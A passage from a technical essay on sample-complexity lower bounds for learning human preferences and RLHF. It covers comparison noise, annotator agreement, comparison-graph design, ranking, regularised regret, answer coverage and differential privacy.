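An answer carries the most information about the size of a gap when the noise σ is moderate. By the tangent argument, the divergence between a gap of Δ and a slightly different gap of Δ + δ is about p(1 − p)δ²/(2σ²) nats. Dividing by σ² makes this small when σ is large. It is also small when σ is very small, because the person hardly ever errs and p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than 1/σ² grows. The maximum is at σ = Δ/2.4, where the person picks the preferred option 92% of the time. At σ = Δ/10, an answer carries only about 1% as much information as at the maximum.

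A perfectly consistent user can reveal the strength of a preference without any noise, for example by saying whether they would wait ten minutes for a frank comment rather than get a gentle one now. The benefit of noise also depends on the learner knowing how the person errs. When Chan and colleagues' learner treated systematic biases as random noise, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior.

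### What careless answers cost

Misclicks and inattention differ from BTL noise because their rate does not depend on what the person values, so they can only remove information. If each answer flips with probability ε after the person has chosen, the KL divergence between any two targets falls to at most (1 − 2ε)² of what it was.

To see why, write the divergence between two "yes" probabilities p and q as an integral, in nats:

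D(p‖q) = ∫ (p − t)/(t(1 − t)) dt, with t running from q to p.

Differentiating both sides with respect to q confirms this. Flipping moves every probability t to ε + (1 − 2ε)t, which is closer to one half. The difference p − t and the step dt each shrink by a factor of 1 − 2ε, so together they contribute a factor of (1 − 2ε)². The denominator t(1 − t) is largest at one half, so flipping can only increase it. The divergence after flipping is therefore at most (1 − 2ε)² times its original value.

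The same factor, (1 − 2ε)², limits mutual information, which is an average of KL divergences. When the clerk miscopied one answer in ten, this factor was 0.64, and the information fell from 0.278 bits to 0.173, or 62% of its original value. In the Fano bound for d trait strengths, flips at this rate raise the minimum risk by a factor of 1/0.64, or 1.56, for the same number of answers.

Liu and colleagues use a slightly different model, in which an annotator considers each pair carefully with probability η and otherwise tosses a coin. A coin toss is wrong half the time, so the flip rate is ε = (1 − η)/2, and the factor (1 − 2ε)² equals η². An annotator who is careful with 80% of the pairs supplies at most 64% of the information that a fully careful one would.

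This carelessness is hard to detect when the pairs are close calls, because careful and careless annotators then give nearly the same mix of answers. Liu and colleagues use Le Cam's method to prove a lower bound on the error of any test for it. An employer who knew the true preference probability of every pair would still have to inspect between 100 and 500 of an annotator's answers to bring that bound down to a reasonable level for PKU, HelpSteer and Ultra, but far fewer for Skywork.

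### From agreement to bits

Developers rarely know the flip rate, but they can measure how often two annotators agree. If both have the same preferences and each flips independently with probability ε, they agree when neither flips or both do:

A = (1 − ε)² + ε² = ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)².

Solving for ε gives

ε = ½(1 − √(2A − 1)).

When the agreement rate A is 73%, 2A − 1 is 0.46 and its square root is 0.678, so the flip rate ε is 0.161 and the capacity is 0.36 bits. At 60% agreement, the flip rate is 0.28 and the capacity is 0.15 bits. At 90%, the flip rate is 0.05 and the capacity is 0.70 bits. The quantity 2A − 1 also equals (1 − 2ε)², the factor by which flips shrink KL divergence.

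The conversion assumes that every question is equally hard, and if that is false, 0.36 bits is too low. Suppose everyone gives the same answer to 46% of the questions and tosses a coin for the rest. Two annotators then still agree on 46% + 27% = 73% of questions. Each answer to a clear question can carry a full bit, and the coin tosses carry nothing, so the average can reach 0.46 bits. No mixture of easy and hard questions can give a higher average, because 1 − h(p) is never more than (2p − 1)², and the average of (2p − 1)² over questions is 2A − 1. A lower bound on error requires an upper limit on information, so the safe figure for 73% agreement is 0.46 bits per answer.

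Liu and colleagues report preference noise above 20% in many datasets. They cite studies from 2023, so the figure may not describe the datasets that developers collect now. If the noise flips each answer independently, a rate of 20% corresponds to 68% agreement and 0.278 bits per answer, the same as for the hurried user of the writing assistant.

Annotators can also disagree because their preferences differ. Suppose 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% the other, and nobody is careless. Two annotators will agree only 52% of the time, so the conversion treats each answer as a slightly biased coin toss. That is correct if the target is the majority's preference, but if each person's own preference never changes, one answer from them reveals it completely. Two annotators can also agree because they share a habit, such as picking the longer answer, and the conversion then overstates what the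 learner gains.

Asking the same person twice can help separate noise from differences between people. Liu and colleagues propose mixing repeated pairs into an annotator's work and counting how often the two labels match. If the 60:40 split comes from people with fixed but different preferences, careful annotators will nearly always match themselves. If everyone wavers, with a 60% chance of picking the first answer each time, their two labels will match only 52% of the time. Both are readings of the random part of the BTL model, and no number of single answers from different people can distinguish them. The test is less reliable if annotators remember their first label and repeat it to be consistent.

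*Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann and colleagues, 2025) examines what predicts disagreement on a professional labelling platform, using repeated labels for more than 200,000 tasks. The main predictors of a worker disagreeing with the majority were ambiguous images, differences between workers, and fatigue within a shift. Only fatigue is clearly the kind of noise the flip rate describes. The tasks were questions about images, such as whether an object is a pedestrian, and these usually have a right answer. Differences between workers probably matter more when workers are asked which of two answers they prefer.

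### How fast people can express information

The question limits each comparison to one bit because it offers only two options. People can express themselves much faster than that. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour in general runs at about 10 bits per second. For an expert typist, they multiply 10 characters per second by about 1 bit per character. English is predictable, so each character carries much less information than if all letters were equally likely, which would give nearly five times as much. For a Rubik's cube champion who inspects the cube for 5.5 seconds and then solves it blindfolded, they divide the 65 bits needed to specify the cube's arrangement by the inspection time, which gives 11.8 bits per second.

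Their other estimates range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to 30–50 for recognising objects. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, consider such figures accurate to about an order of magnitude. Part of the uncertainty comes from the method. *On the information rate of phones, syllables and words* (2026) explains that nobody knows the true probabilities of words in context, so researchers estimate bit rates with a model that predicts each word from the ones before it, and the result depends on that model.

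*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out that the estimate of 10 bits per second counts only differences that change the outcome of a task. Pressing a key harder does not change the text, so it adds nothing to a typist's rate. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would make the rate vastly higher. For conscious tasks, though, he called the argument "pretty airtight". Choosing between two answers is a conscious task, so his objection mostly doesn't apply here.

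A rater who compares one pair a minute for eight hours gives 480 answers, which carry about 175 bits at 0.36 bits each. Even at the low estimate of 10 bits per second, the same person could express 288,000 bits in that time. The two-way choice would still be the tighter limit if the human rate were ten times lower. Most of what people type or say in a day has nothing to do with their values, so the larger number is a ceiling on what a learner could collect. Graded answers such as "slightly better" and "significantly better" carry a little more information than a two-way choice, but *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou et al., 2026) argues that current training methods largely ignore it.

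## How many comparisons does it take to learn a person's scores or rankings?

A BTL answer gives less information about which candidate target is correct when the candidates are closer together. The number of answers a learner needs therefore depends on how precisely it must know the target and how many unknown numbers the target contains. A reward that depends on d features is simple enough to work through in full.

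### A reward with d features

Suppose the writing assistant's user values a comment by a weighted sum of its d features. The target θ is the list of d weights. Each question shows two comments whose features differ by a unit vector u in a random direction. With a noise scale of 1, the log-odds of picking the first comment are θ·u. The loss is the total squared error of the estimated weights.

1. **Candidates.** As with the d trait strengths, the candidates are at least 2^(d/8) lists of weights +δ or −δ from a Varshamov-Gilbert packing, for d ≥ 8. Any two differ in at least d/8 signs, each of which adds 4δ² to their squared distance, so that squared distance is between δ²d/2 and 4δ²d.
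2. **Cost of a mistake.** Naming the wrong candidate again costs at least δ²d/8, a quarter of the smallest squared distance.
3. **Information.** If two candidates differ by a vector a, their log-odds differ by a·u, and the logistic bound limits the divergence to (a·u)²/8 nats. The squares of u's d coordinates add up to 1, so each averages 1/d, and the cross terms average zero. The mean of (a·u)² is therefore the squared length of a divided by d, which is at most 4δ². One answer carries at most δ²/2 nats, and n answers at most nδ²/2.
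4. **Choice of δ.** The candidates have an entropy of at least (d/8) ln 2 nats. Setting nδ²/2 to a quarter of that gives δ² = d ln 2/(16n).
5. **Fano's inequality.** The chance of naming the wrong candidate is at least 1 − 1/4 − 8/d, where 8/d is the log 2 term divided by (d/8) ln 2.

Multiplying the cost by the chance of a mistake gives

R* ≥ (ln 2/128) × (d²/n) × (3/4 − 8/d).

At d = 64 there are at least 256 candidates, so identifying one takes at least 8 bits, and the answers provide at most 2. The chance of a mistake is therefore at least 1 − (2 + 1)/8 = 5/8. With δ² = 2.77/n, each mistake adds a loss of at least 22.2/n, so the risk is at least 13.9/n. The candidates must also be possible targets. Their squared length is 177/n, so if the weights are known to have length at most 1, the bound applies once there are at least 178 answers.

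The risk grows with d² because there are d weights to estimate and each answer depends on all of them, so only about 1/d of its information concerns any one weight. The bound is the same as the earlier one, where each question concerned a single trait and each trait received only n/d of the answers.

Here too, the bound has the right rate, but its constant is far too low. When the weights are small, a near-even answer measures θ·u with a variance of about 4. Maximum likelihood, which picks the weights that make the observed answers most probable, then has a total squared error close to 4d²/n for large n. At d = 64 that is 16,384/n, about 1,200 times the bound. Part of the gap comes from step 3, which compares candidates with each other. Comparing each candidate with a coin toss instead cuts the limit on information to nδ²/8 and raises the bound to 55/n. Assouad's lemma gives a bound of about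 1,200/n. For a total squared error of 0.01, the minimum number of answers is about 1,400 by the Fano bound and about 120,000 by Assouad's, while maximum likelihood needs about 1.6 million.

The rate falls to d/n if the learner only has to predict score gaps on questions like those it asked, because the average squared error of a·u is 1/d of the squared length of a. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, measure error this way and study people who care about only k of the d features, as when a buyer chooses a phone by price, camera and interface. The best possible rate is then k log(d/k)/n. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, k log(d/k) is 46, so the number of answers needed might fall by a factor of about 20. The method that attains this rate tries every set of k features, which is impractical for large d. A standard alternative,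 which penalises the sum of the absolute weights, comes close if the questions cover the features evenly enough.

### Scores for a list of items

Now suppose the d comments have no features, and each has its own score. A learner who knows the scores of 63 comments knows nothing about the 64th until somebody compares it with another, so it matters which pairs people compare.

Shah and colleagues describe the chosen pairs as a graph, with a point for each item and a line between any two items that people compare. The graph's Laplacian, L, is a d × d matrix. Each diagonal entry is the share of comparisons that include that item, and each off-diagonal entry is minus the share of comparisons between those two items. If v lists the error in each item's estimated score, then vᵀLv is the average of (v_a − v_b)² over the comparisons made, which is the mean squared error of the estimated score gaps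 on the compared pairs.

This way of measuring error makes the lower bound simple. Adding the logistic bound over n answers shows that the divergence between two score lists w and w′ is at most

n (w − w′)ᵀL(w − w′)/(8σ²).

The same quantity determines both how large an error it is to confuse two candidates and how easily the answers distinguish them, so the choice of pairs cancels out. Shah and colleagues build a packing fitted to L, in which candidates lie further apart in the directions that the comparisons measure poorly. Applying Fano's inequality to this packing shows that every method has a worst-case error of at least a constant times σ²d/n. Maximum likelihood achieves the same rate on any connected graph.

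An earlier version of this work gives the constants. For BTL answers about more than nine items, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, prove that the minimax risk lies between

0.001 σ²d/n and 1.37 (e^(B/σ) + e^(−B/σ))⁴ σ²d/n,

where no score is further than B from zero. If B = σ, the upper constant is 124, and if B = 2σ it is about 4,400. So "matching up to constants" can leave a factor of more than 100,000 between the bounds. When the scores are nearly equal and n is large, the error of maximum likelihood is close to 4σ²(d − 1)/n. The upper bound is thus also very cautious for such scores, though nearly certain answers do make gaps harder to estimate.

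The theorem needs several conditions:

- **Bounded scores.** Without a known B, the minimax risk is infinite. With probability at least 2^(−n), the better item wins every comparison, and those answers fit the true scores multiplied by any large number equally well.
- **A connected graph.** If no chain of comparisons links two groups of items, adding 5 to every score in one group changes no answer's probability.
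- **A known noise model.** The learner must know σ and the curve that turns score gaps into probabilities.
- **Enough answers.** With too few, the candidates that the proof needs would have scores beyond B.

The pairs must also be fixed in advance, which rules out choosing each question in the light of earlier answers.

### Why some sets of pairs waste answers

If the learner needs the scores themselves, the loss is the ordinary squared distance, and the error depends on the comparison graph. Each eigenvalue of L measures how much the comparisons reveal about one pattern of scores, such as "the first half of the list is better than the second". The error along a pattern with eigenvalue λ is proportional to σ²/(nλ). One eigenvalue is zero, for the pattern that raises every score equally, and the other d − 1 add up to 2. The total error over those d − 1 patterns is smallest when their eigenvalues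 all equal 2/(d − 1), which makes it proportional to σ²(d − 1)²/(2n). Shah and colleagues prove that no choice of pairs can achieve an error of lower order than σ²d²/n.

When people compare each item only with its neighbours in a chain, the error is much larger for some gaps than for others. If 20 items have nearly equal scores and each of the 19 links gets n/19 answers, the variance of each link's estimated gap is about 76σ²/n. The learner must add up all 19 gaps to compare the two ends, which raises the variance to 1,444σ²/n. If people instead spread the n answers evenly over all 190 pairs, the variance of every estimated gap, including the one between those two items, is 76σ²/n.

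The table gives the rates that Shah and colleagues prove for total squared error, and the large-sample error of maximum likelihood for 20 nearly equal items.

| Pairs compared | Rate of the minimax risk | Error for 20 items, relative to all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | d²/n | 1 |
| One item with each of the others (a star) | d²/n | 1.9 |
| All pairs within two halves, one pair between them | between d³/n and d⁴/n | 3.9 |
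| Neighbours in a chain | between d³/n and d⁴/n | 7.0 |

The chain's disadvantage grows with the number of items, reaching a factor of about 34 for 100 items. Comparing all pairs is impractical for long lists, since 1,000 items make 499,500 pairs. An expander graph, in which each item appears in only a few pairs but every large group is well linked to the rest, has the same d²/n rate as comparing all pairs.

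The chain calculation is the same as adding resistors in series. *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama, 2019) makes this analogy exact by treating each compared pair as a resistor. Once people have compared each of these pairs often enough, the relative error in the estimated qualities grows with the square root of the graph's total resistance, and no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors.

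The total error can be small even when one item's score is badly wrong. *ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs* (Li, Shrotriya and Rinaldo, 2021) bounds the largest error in any single score, assuming little more about the comparison graph than that it is connected. The bound grows exponentially with the largest score gap between items that people compare directly, but depends only weakly on the gap between the best and worst items overall. A long list with a wide range of scores is therefore less of a problem if people mostly compare items of similar quality and the graph has no bottlenecks.

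Shah and colleagues tested how the choice of pairs affects error, using workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each of three tasks, judging the areas of circles, people's ages and the distances between cities, they randomly assigned each of 140 workers to one of five comparison graphs. Comparing all pairs gave the lowest errors and the chain graph gave the highest, as the theory predicts. Unlike these tasks, though, questions about values may not have right answers.

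### Comparisons or ratings?

Ratings out of 100 scale no better than choices between two options, even though a rating looks far more informative. Suppose people give n ratings in total, n/d for each of d items, and each rating has normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ_c. The average rating of one item then has a variance of σ_c²d/n, and the total over all items is σ_c²d²/n. The error from comparisons also scales as d²/n, so a longer list or a larger budget favours neither method. Shah and colleagues conclude that the better choice depends on how noisy each kind of answer is.

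The constants in these bounds are rarely tight enough to show whether comparisons or ratings are better. Under the Thurstone model with B = σ, the bounds guarantee that comparisons are better only if ratings are about 100 times noisier, and that ratings are better only if comparisons are about 240 times noisier. For many answers about nearly equal items, a direct calculation is much sharper. The error from comparisons is about 0.79σ²d²/n, so comparisons are better if their noise σ is below about 1.13 times the rating noise σ_c. If a person compares two items by silently rating each and reporting the higher, the noise of the two ratings combines to give σ = 1.41σ_c, so ratings are better.

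People do not seem to compare in this way. Shah and colleagues gave each of seven tasks to 100 workers on Mechanical Turk. On average, half the workers on a task made comparisons and the rest gave numbers. The researchers turned the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher.

| Task | Error, direct comparison | Error, converted from numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% |
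| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% |

Comparisons were also faster, taking 44% to 73% as long as scoring. The size of the advantage is less certain than its direction, because the 2014 paper by Shah and colleagues puts the converted error for city distances at 46% instead of 20%. Comparisons had little or no advantage in the last two tasks, which are the closest to questions about values. Those tasks have no right answer, so their "error" is the rate at which workers disagreed, which includes real differences in taste.

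When Shah and colleagues combined the answers of five workers at a time, comparisons gave more accurate scores than ratings for distances and piano notes, but very slightly less accurate scores for spelling mistakes. Comparisons gave more accurate rankings in all three tasks.

Ratings have a baseline that drifts, for example when a rater is generous to every answer to an easy prompt. A learner with several ratings for each prompt can remove this shared part by subtracting one rating from another. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with fitting the ratings directly. When the learner chooses from a finite list of reward functions, subtraction removes an error term that remains in the guarantee for direct fitting however much data there is. For linear rewards, neither method is always better, because subtraction also discards information. If the answers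 to each prompt have similar features, their differences are small and the estimate becomes noisier. Most of these results are upper bounds for these two methods, so they are weaker evidence about what is possible than a minimax lower bound would be.

### Recovering only the ranking

Many decisions need only a ranking, or just the best few items. There are 20! possible rankings of 20 items, so identifying one takes 61.1 bits. If noise flips each answer with probability 0.2, the weak form of Fano's inequality implies that the learner needs at least 195 answers to reduce the chance of error to 10%, whatever yes/no questions it asks.

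That count treats all pairs as equally hard. In practice the difficulty lies in items of nearly equal rank, and Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, build it into the bound. They rank items by the probability of beating an item drawn at random from the list. To find the top k, the learner must separate the item in place k from the next one, and Δ is the gap between their probabilities. If people compare pairs chosen at random, every method has at least a 1/7 chance of getting the top k wrong for some preferences unless the number of comparisons is at least about

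(d − 1) ln d/(98Δ²).

Counting each item's wins succeeds almost certainly with 32(d − 1) ln d/Δ² comparisons. For 20 items and a gap of 0.05, the lower bound is about 230 comparisons and this guarantee requires about 730,000. The constants again differ greatly, partly because the guarantee allows a failure probability of only 20^(−14). Halving Δ quadruples both figures. A full ranking needs every neighbouring gap to be large enough. The gaps add up to less than 1, so the smallest is at most 1/(d − 1), and the guarantee for counting wins therefore requires at least on the order of d³ log d comparisons.

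A ranking doesn't show how strongly a person prefers one item to another, but the guarantee for counting wins doesn't require the BTL model, a noise scale or a bound on the scores. The lower bound holds even if the learner knows that BTL is correct, so knowing this could reduce the number of comparisons by at most a constant factor in the worst case.

However, the ranking can depend on which items are on the list if preferences do not follow a consistent order. Suppose a user picks A over B 60% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 50% of the time. A ranks first when the list has only A and B, but adding C moves B ahead because B then wins more often on average.

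### When no single score explains the choices

BTL and Thurstone both assume that one score per item determines every choice probability. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with four cars in which this fails. A buyer always picks the more economical car if the difference in fuel economy is large, and otherwise goes mostly by comfort. The buyer prefers car 1 to car 2 with probability 6/8, 3 to 4 with probability 5/8, 1 to 3 with probability 7/8, and 2 to 4 with probability 1. If each car has one score, the first two probabilities imply that s₁ − s₂ > s₃ − s₄, which rearranges to s₁ − s₃ > s₂ − s₄. The buyer should then prefer 1 to 3 with a higher probability than 2 to 4, but the actual probabilities are 7/8 and 1.

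This buyer satisfies a weaker assumption, strong stochastic transitivity, which requires only that the items can be ordered so that a higher item is at least as likely as a lower one to beat any third item. The target is then the whole table of d² choice probabilities. If people compare each pair once, Shah and colleagues show that the minimax squared error per entry lies between a constant times 1/d and a constant times (log d)²/d. Models with one score per item also have an error of order 1/d, so the much weaker assumption increases the error by at most logarithmic factors.

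To see where the lower bound comes from, suppose the items are grouped into neighbouring pairs. Choices between items from different pairs are certain, while the probability within each pair can be anywhere from 1/2 to 1. The learner sees one answer per pair, which leaves a constant squared error in d of the d² entries, so the average squared error is of order 1/d.

Because it assumes so little, the learner no longer has scores on a common scale, and the estimator that reaches the best rate has to search through all possible orders of the items. The practical methods that Shah and colleagues examined all have larger worst-case errors. Weakening the assumption further to weak stochastic transitivity, which requires only that the majority preferences form no cycle, makes the worst-case error almost as large as with no assumption at all.

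Assuming only strong stochastic transitivity makes learning only slightly harder, but this also depends on comparing all pairs or a random selection of them. Pananjady, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons*, show that with a fixed selection, some error can remain even after unlimited answers about every selected pair. In a star design, for example, people compare one reference comment with each of 19 others. This works well under BTL, because how often each comment beats the reference reveals its score. Under strong stochastic transitivity, all 19 might beat the reference every time, and the answers would reveal nothing about their order. The worst-case squared error per entry is at least 0.21, while guessing 50% for every pair, with no data, guarantees an error of at most 0.24. Pananjady and colleagues also show that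 if the learner instead assigns items at random to positions in the graph, the average error can vanish for many common graphs, at rates that depend on how many comparisons each item takes part in.

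## What changes when the learned reward is used to choose behaviour?

The bounds on comparisons limit how accurately a learner can know people's scores or rankings. In RLHF, the scores are a means of choosing behaviour, because developers train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The result is a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. Users care about the true value of those answers, so the natural loss is regret, the value lost by acting on the learned reward:

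regret = (average true reward of the best policy) − (average true reward of the learned policy).

### Reward error and regret are different things

Suppose the writing assistant chooses among 1,000 comments on a draft. One is worth 1 to the user and the rest are worth 0. One reward model scores the good comment correctly and spreads the other scores evenly between −20 and 0. Its mean squared error is about 133, but a greedy policy, which always picks the comment with the highest learned score, picks the good comment, so its regret is 0. Another reward model scores 999 comments correctly and gives one worthless comment a score of 1.1. Its mean squared error is 0.0012, but the greedy policy picks the worthless comment, so its regret is 1, the largest possible.

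The average hides the single bad score, while maximising the learned reward picks out exactly the answers whose scores are too high. The largest error in any one score does limit regret. If a* is the best answer, â the greedy choice, r the true reward and r̂ the learned one, then

r(a*) − r(â) = [r(a*) − r̂(a*)] + [r̂(a*) − r̂(â)] + [r̂(â) − r(â)].

The middle term is never positive because â has the highest learned score, so the regret is at most twice the largest error. A proof that the scores must contain errors does not show that the regret must be positive, so lower bounds on regret need separate proofs.

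### What human noise costs

Suppose there are d equally common kinds of prompt, each with two possible answers, one better than the other by Δ. The learner does not know which is better. People compare each pair of answers n/d times, following the BTL model with a noise scale of 1. If two targets differ on one kind of prompt, the log-odds of preferring the first answer to that prompt are Δ under one target and −Δ under the other. The logistic bound limits the divergence between the two targets to (2Δ)²/8 × n/d = nΔ²/(2d) nats.

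Picking the wrong answer for one kind of prompt adds Δ/d to the regret. Assouad's lemma, which adds up a two-target test for each kind, gives

regret ≥ (Δ/2) × (1 − (Δ/2)√(n/d)).

The right side is largest at Δ = √(d/n), where it equals 0.25√(d/n). Picking the majority's favourite for each kind of prompt has a worst-case regret of about 0.34√(d/n), so the lower and upper bounds nearly agree. With 100 kinds of prompt and 10,000 comparisons, the bounds are 0.025 and 0.034. To reduce the regret to ε, the learner needs on the order of d/ε² comparisons.

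Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, an early theoretical treatment of RLHF, proved a lower bound of this form for any reward that is a weighted sum of d known features. For d > 6 and large enough n, every method has a worst-case regret of at least a constant times

Λ√(d/n).

Λ is large when coverage is poor, meaning that the compared pairs provide little information about the features of the answers the best policy would choose. In the example above, if only one in every C comparisons concerned the relevant answers, the number of useful comparisons would fall from n to n/C and the regret would rise by a factor of √C. Λ accounts for this increase. Zhu and colleagues also give a method that achieves this rate, although the constant in its guarantee grows exponentially with the size of the rewards.

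### Why regularisation makes learning faster

Developers usually also penalise the model for moving away from the starting policy π₀, the language model as it was before RLHF. They maximise

average reward − λD(π‖π₀),

where D is the KL divergence in nats and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective, π*, multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Solving that formula for r and putting it back into the objective shows that any policy π falls short of the maximum by exactly

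λD(π‖π*).

With two answers, the log-odds of the regularised policy are the learned reward gap divided by λ, plus a constant set by the starting policy. If the learned gap is wrong by e, the log-odds are wrong by e/λ, and the logistic bound limits the regret to e²/(8λ). After n comparisons of two nearly tied answers, e² averages about 4/n, so the average regret is at most about 1/(2λn). The learner therefore needs on the order of 1/ε labels for a regret of ε, compared with 1/ε² before.

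| Comparisons of the two answers | Worst-case regret, greedy | Limit on regularised regret, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.034 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.0034 | 0.0005 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00034 | 0.000005 |

The greedy policy switches completely from one answer to the other when the learned gap changes sign, while the regularised policy shifts gradually. A small shift away from an optimum lowers the objective very little.

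Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove the 1/ε rate for a fixed set of labels in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, including for preferences that no single score per answer can explain. Their proof relies on a bound that holds when rewards are between 0 and 1: every policy that could be optimal keeps each answer's probability within a factor of e^(1/λ) of its starting value.

The faster rate may matter only after many comparisons. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) cites λ values around 0.01 and 0.02 as the best reported for InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF. At λ = 0.02, the two-answer limit of 1/(2λn) falls below the greedy policy's regret only after about 5,400 comparisons of the same pair.

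Regularised regret also uses a different benchmark, the regularised optimum. Suppose the starting policy gives a frank comment 1% of the time and a gentle one 99% of the time, the frank comment is better by 1, and λ is 0.5. The regularised optimum then gives the frank comment only 7% of the time. A learner that matches this policy has no regularised regret, but its expected value is 0.93 lower than if it were always frank.

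The faster rate disappears when loss is measured against the best answer. The regularised optimum itself loses at most λL, where L is the natural logarithm of 1 over the best answer's starting probability. In the two-answer problem, the total loss is at most about λL + 1/(2λn). Choosing λ = 1/√(2nL) minimises this bound, giving √(2L/n), so a loss of ε again takes on the order of 1/ε² labels.

### Answers that raters rarely or never see

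More labels may not help if they concern the wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four answers in which the greedy policy based on maximum likelihood has an expected regret of at least 0.1 for every n > 1. A simpler example shows how this can happen. Suppose a comment is one noise scale worse than the best comment and is compared only once, with the best comment. It has a 27% chance of winning. If it wins, maximum likelihood gives it the highest score allowed and the greedy policy picks it. The expected regret is therefore about 0.27, no matter how many times the other comments are compared.

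The greedy method causes this failure. Zhu and colleagues avoid it by using a pessimistic method, which judges each policy by the lowest value consistent with the data. A comment with one lucky win still has a wide range of plausible scores, so the pessimistic method chooses the comment with stronger evidence of being good. In the four-answer problem, the pessimistic method's regret falls as 1/√n.

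No method can learn about an answer that never appears. Suppose the starting policy gives one of two answers with probability q, and that answer is either better than the other by 1 or worse by 1. Developers draw both answers in every comparison from the starting policy, so n comparisons use 2n draws, and the rare answer is missing from all of them with probability (1 − q)^(2n). The data are then identical under both targets. By Le Cam's two-target method, the worst-case regret is at least

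½(1 − q)^(2n).

At q = 1/1,000, this is still 0.25 after 346 comparisons, even if the raters never make a mistake. At q = 0, it stays at 0.5 for any number of labels.

Regularisation does not remove the problem, because the regularised optimum may often use an answer that the starting policy almost never gives. With a reward gap of 1 and λ = 0.1, the optimum gives both answers equally often when the better one has a starting probability of about 1 in 22,000, or e^(−10). The number of comparisons needed before that answer is likely to appear grows as e^(1/λ). Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, credit Foster and colleagues, and Xie and colleagues in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024), with proofs that use such skewed two-answer policies. They say the resulting limit applies to any learner that starts from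 such a policy, whether or not it collects new labels as it learns. But the argument depends on sampling answers from the policy. If someone could write out both answers and show them to a rater, a few comparisons would be enough.

Those proofs show how many labels a learner needs before it can start to learn. Kim and colleagues bound how fast the error can fall after that, for any method that uses a fixed set of labels on answers from the starting policy. Their hard instance has d + 1 answers. The starting policy gives one of them with probability 1 − q and divides the remaining q equally among the other d. The target policy gives all the answers with about equal probability.

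The candidate targets differ only in whether each rare answer's score is slightly higher or lower, by an amount τ. A Varshamov-Gilbert packing keeps them far enough apart. A comparison can help to distinguish two candidates only if it includes a rare answer, so the average divergence is at most qτ² nats per label. With τ² set to a small constant times d/(nq), Fano's inequality shows that the learner names the wrong candidate at least half the time. For large enough n, the KL divergence between the target policy and the learned one is therefore at least a constant times

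d/(nq).

Without the rare answers, the rate would be d/n, so n labels are worth only about nq. If the rare answers make up 1% of what the model produces, 100,000 labels are worth about 1,000. Kim and colleagues write the bound as C/n, where C is the worst coverage of any starting policy within distance R of the target. Here, C is about d/q.

A learner can do better by collecting new labels on answers from the updated model, because answers that were rare at first become more common. Kim and colleagues show that a learner with a fixed set of labels needs at least about C/ε² of them to estimate the target's parameters to within ε. A learner that collects labels in rounds needs about R²/ε² or C ln(R/ε), whichever is larger. For C = 1,000, R = 7 and ε = 0.01, these come to 10 million and 490,000 labels. Both figures leave out constants, further logarithms and the dependence on d, so their ratio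 is only a rough guide.

Collecting new labels can still fail if the learner chooses poor comparisons. Li and Yan study three answers worth 1, 0 and 0, with a starting policy that gives each equally often. An existing exploration method, value-incentivised preference optimisation, favours answers whose value is uncertain relative to a baseline, which here is mostly the good answer. If the first comparison leaves out the good answer, the method tends to keep comparing the two worthless ones, which reveals nothing about how either compares with the good one. With probability at least 16%, its regularised regret stays above 0.5 for about ½e^(r/λ) rounds, where r is the largest reward allowed. At r/λ = 10, that is about 11,000 rounds. Li and Yan's own method compares answers from successive policies, and its regret grows only polynomially with all the problem's parameters, so the long delay comes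 from the older method and does not apply to every learner.

More careful raters cannot make up for answers they are never shown. If raters never made mistakes, the 0.25√(d/n) bound, which comes from human noise, would disappear, because one comparison would settle each kind of prompt. The ½(1 − q)^(2n) bound, which comes from missing options, would not change. Kim and colleagues' bound combines both causes, since noise produces the d/n rate and rarity reduces n to nq. They also analyse a learner that sees exact differences in reward instead of noisy choices. Its error after one round falls as 1/n instead of 1/√n, but is still multiplied by a coverage factor.

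### What privacy costs

Prompts can contain sensitive details, such as a medical history, and attackers can sometimes extract training data from language models. Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single record, which here consists of a prompt, two answers and a label. Replacing one record can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^b, apart from a small failure probability δ, so a smaller b means stronger privacy.

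Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, prove what they believe to be the first minimax lower bound for RLHF under this constraint. For a reward with d features, b ≤ 1, δ ≤ b and n at least a constant times d, the regularised regret is at least a constant times

max{d/n, min(1/(nb), d/(n²b²))},

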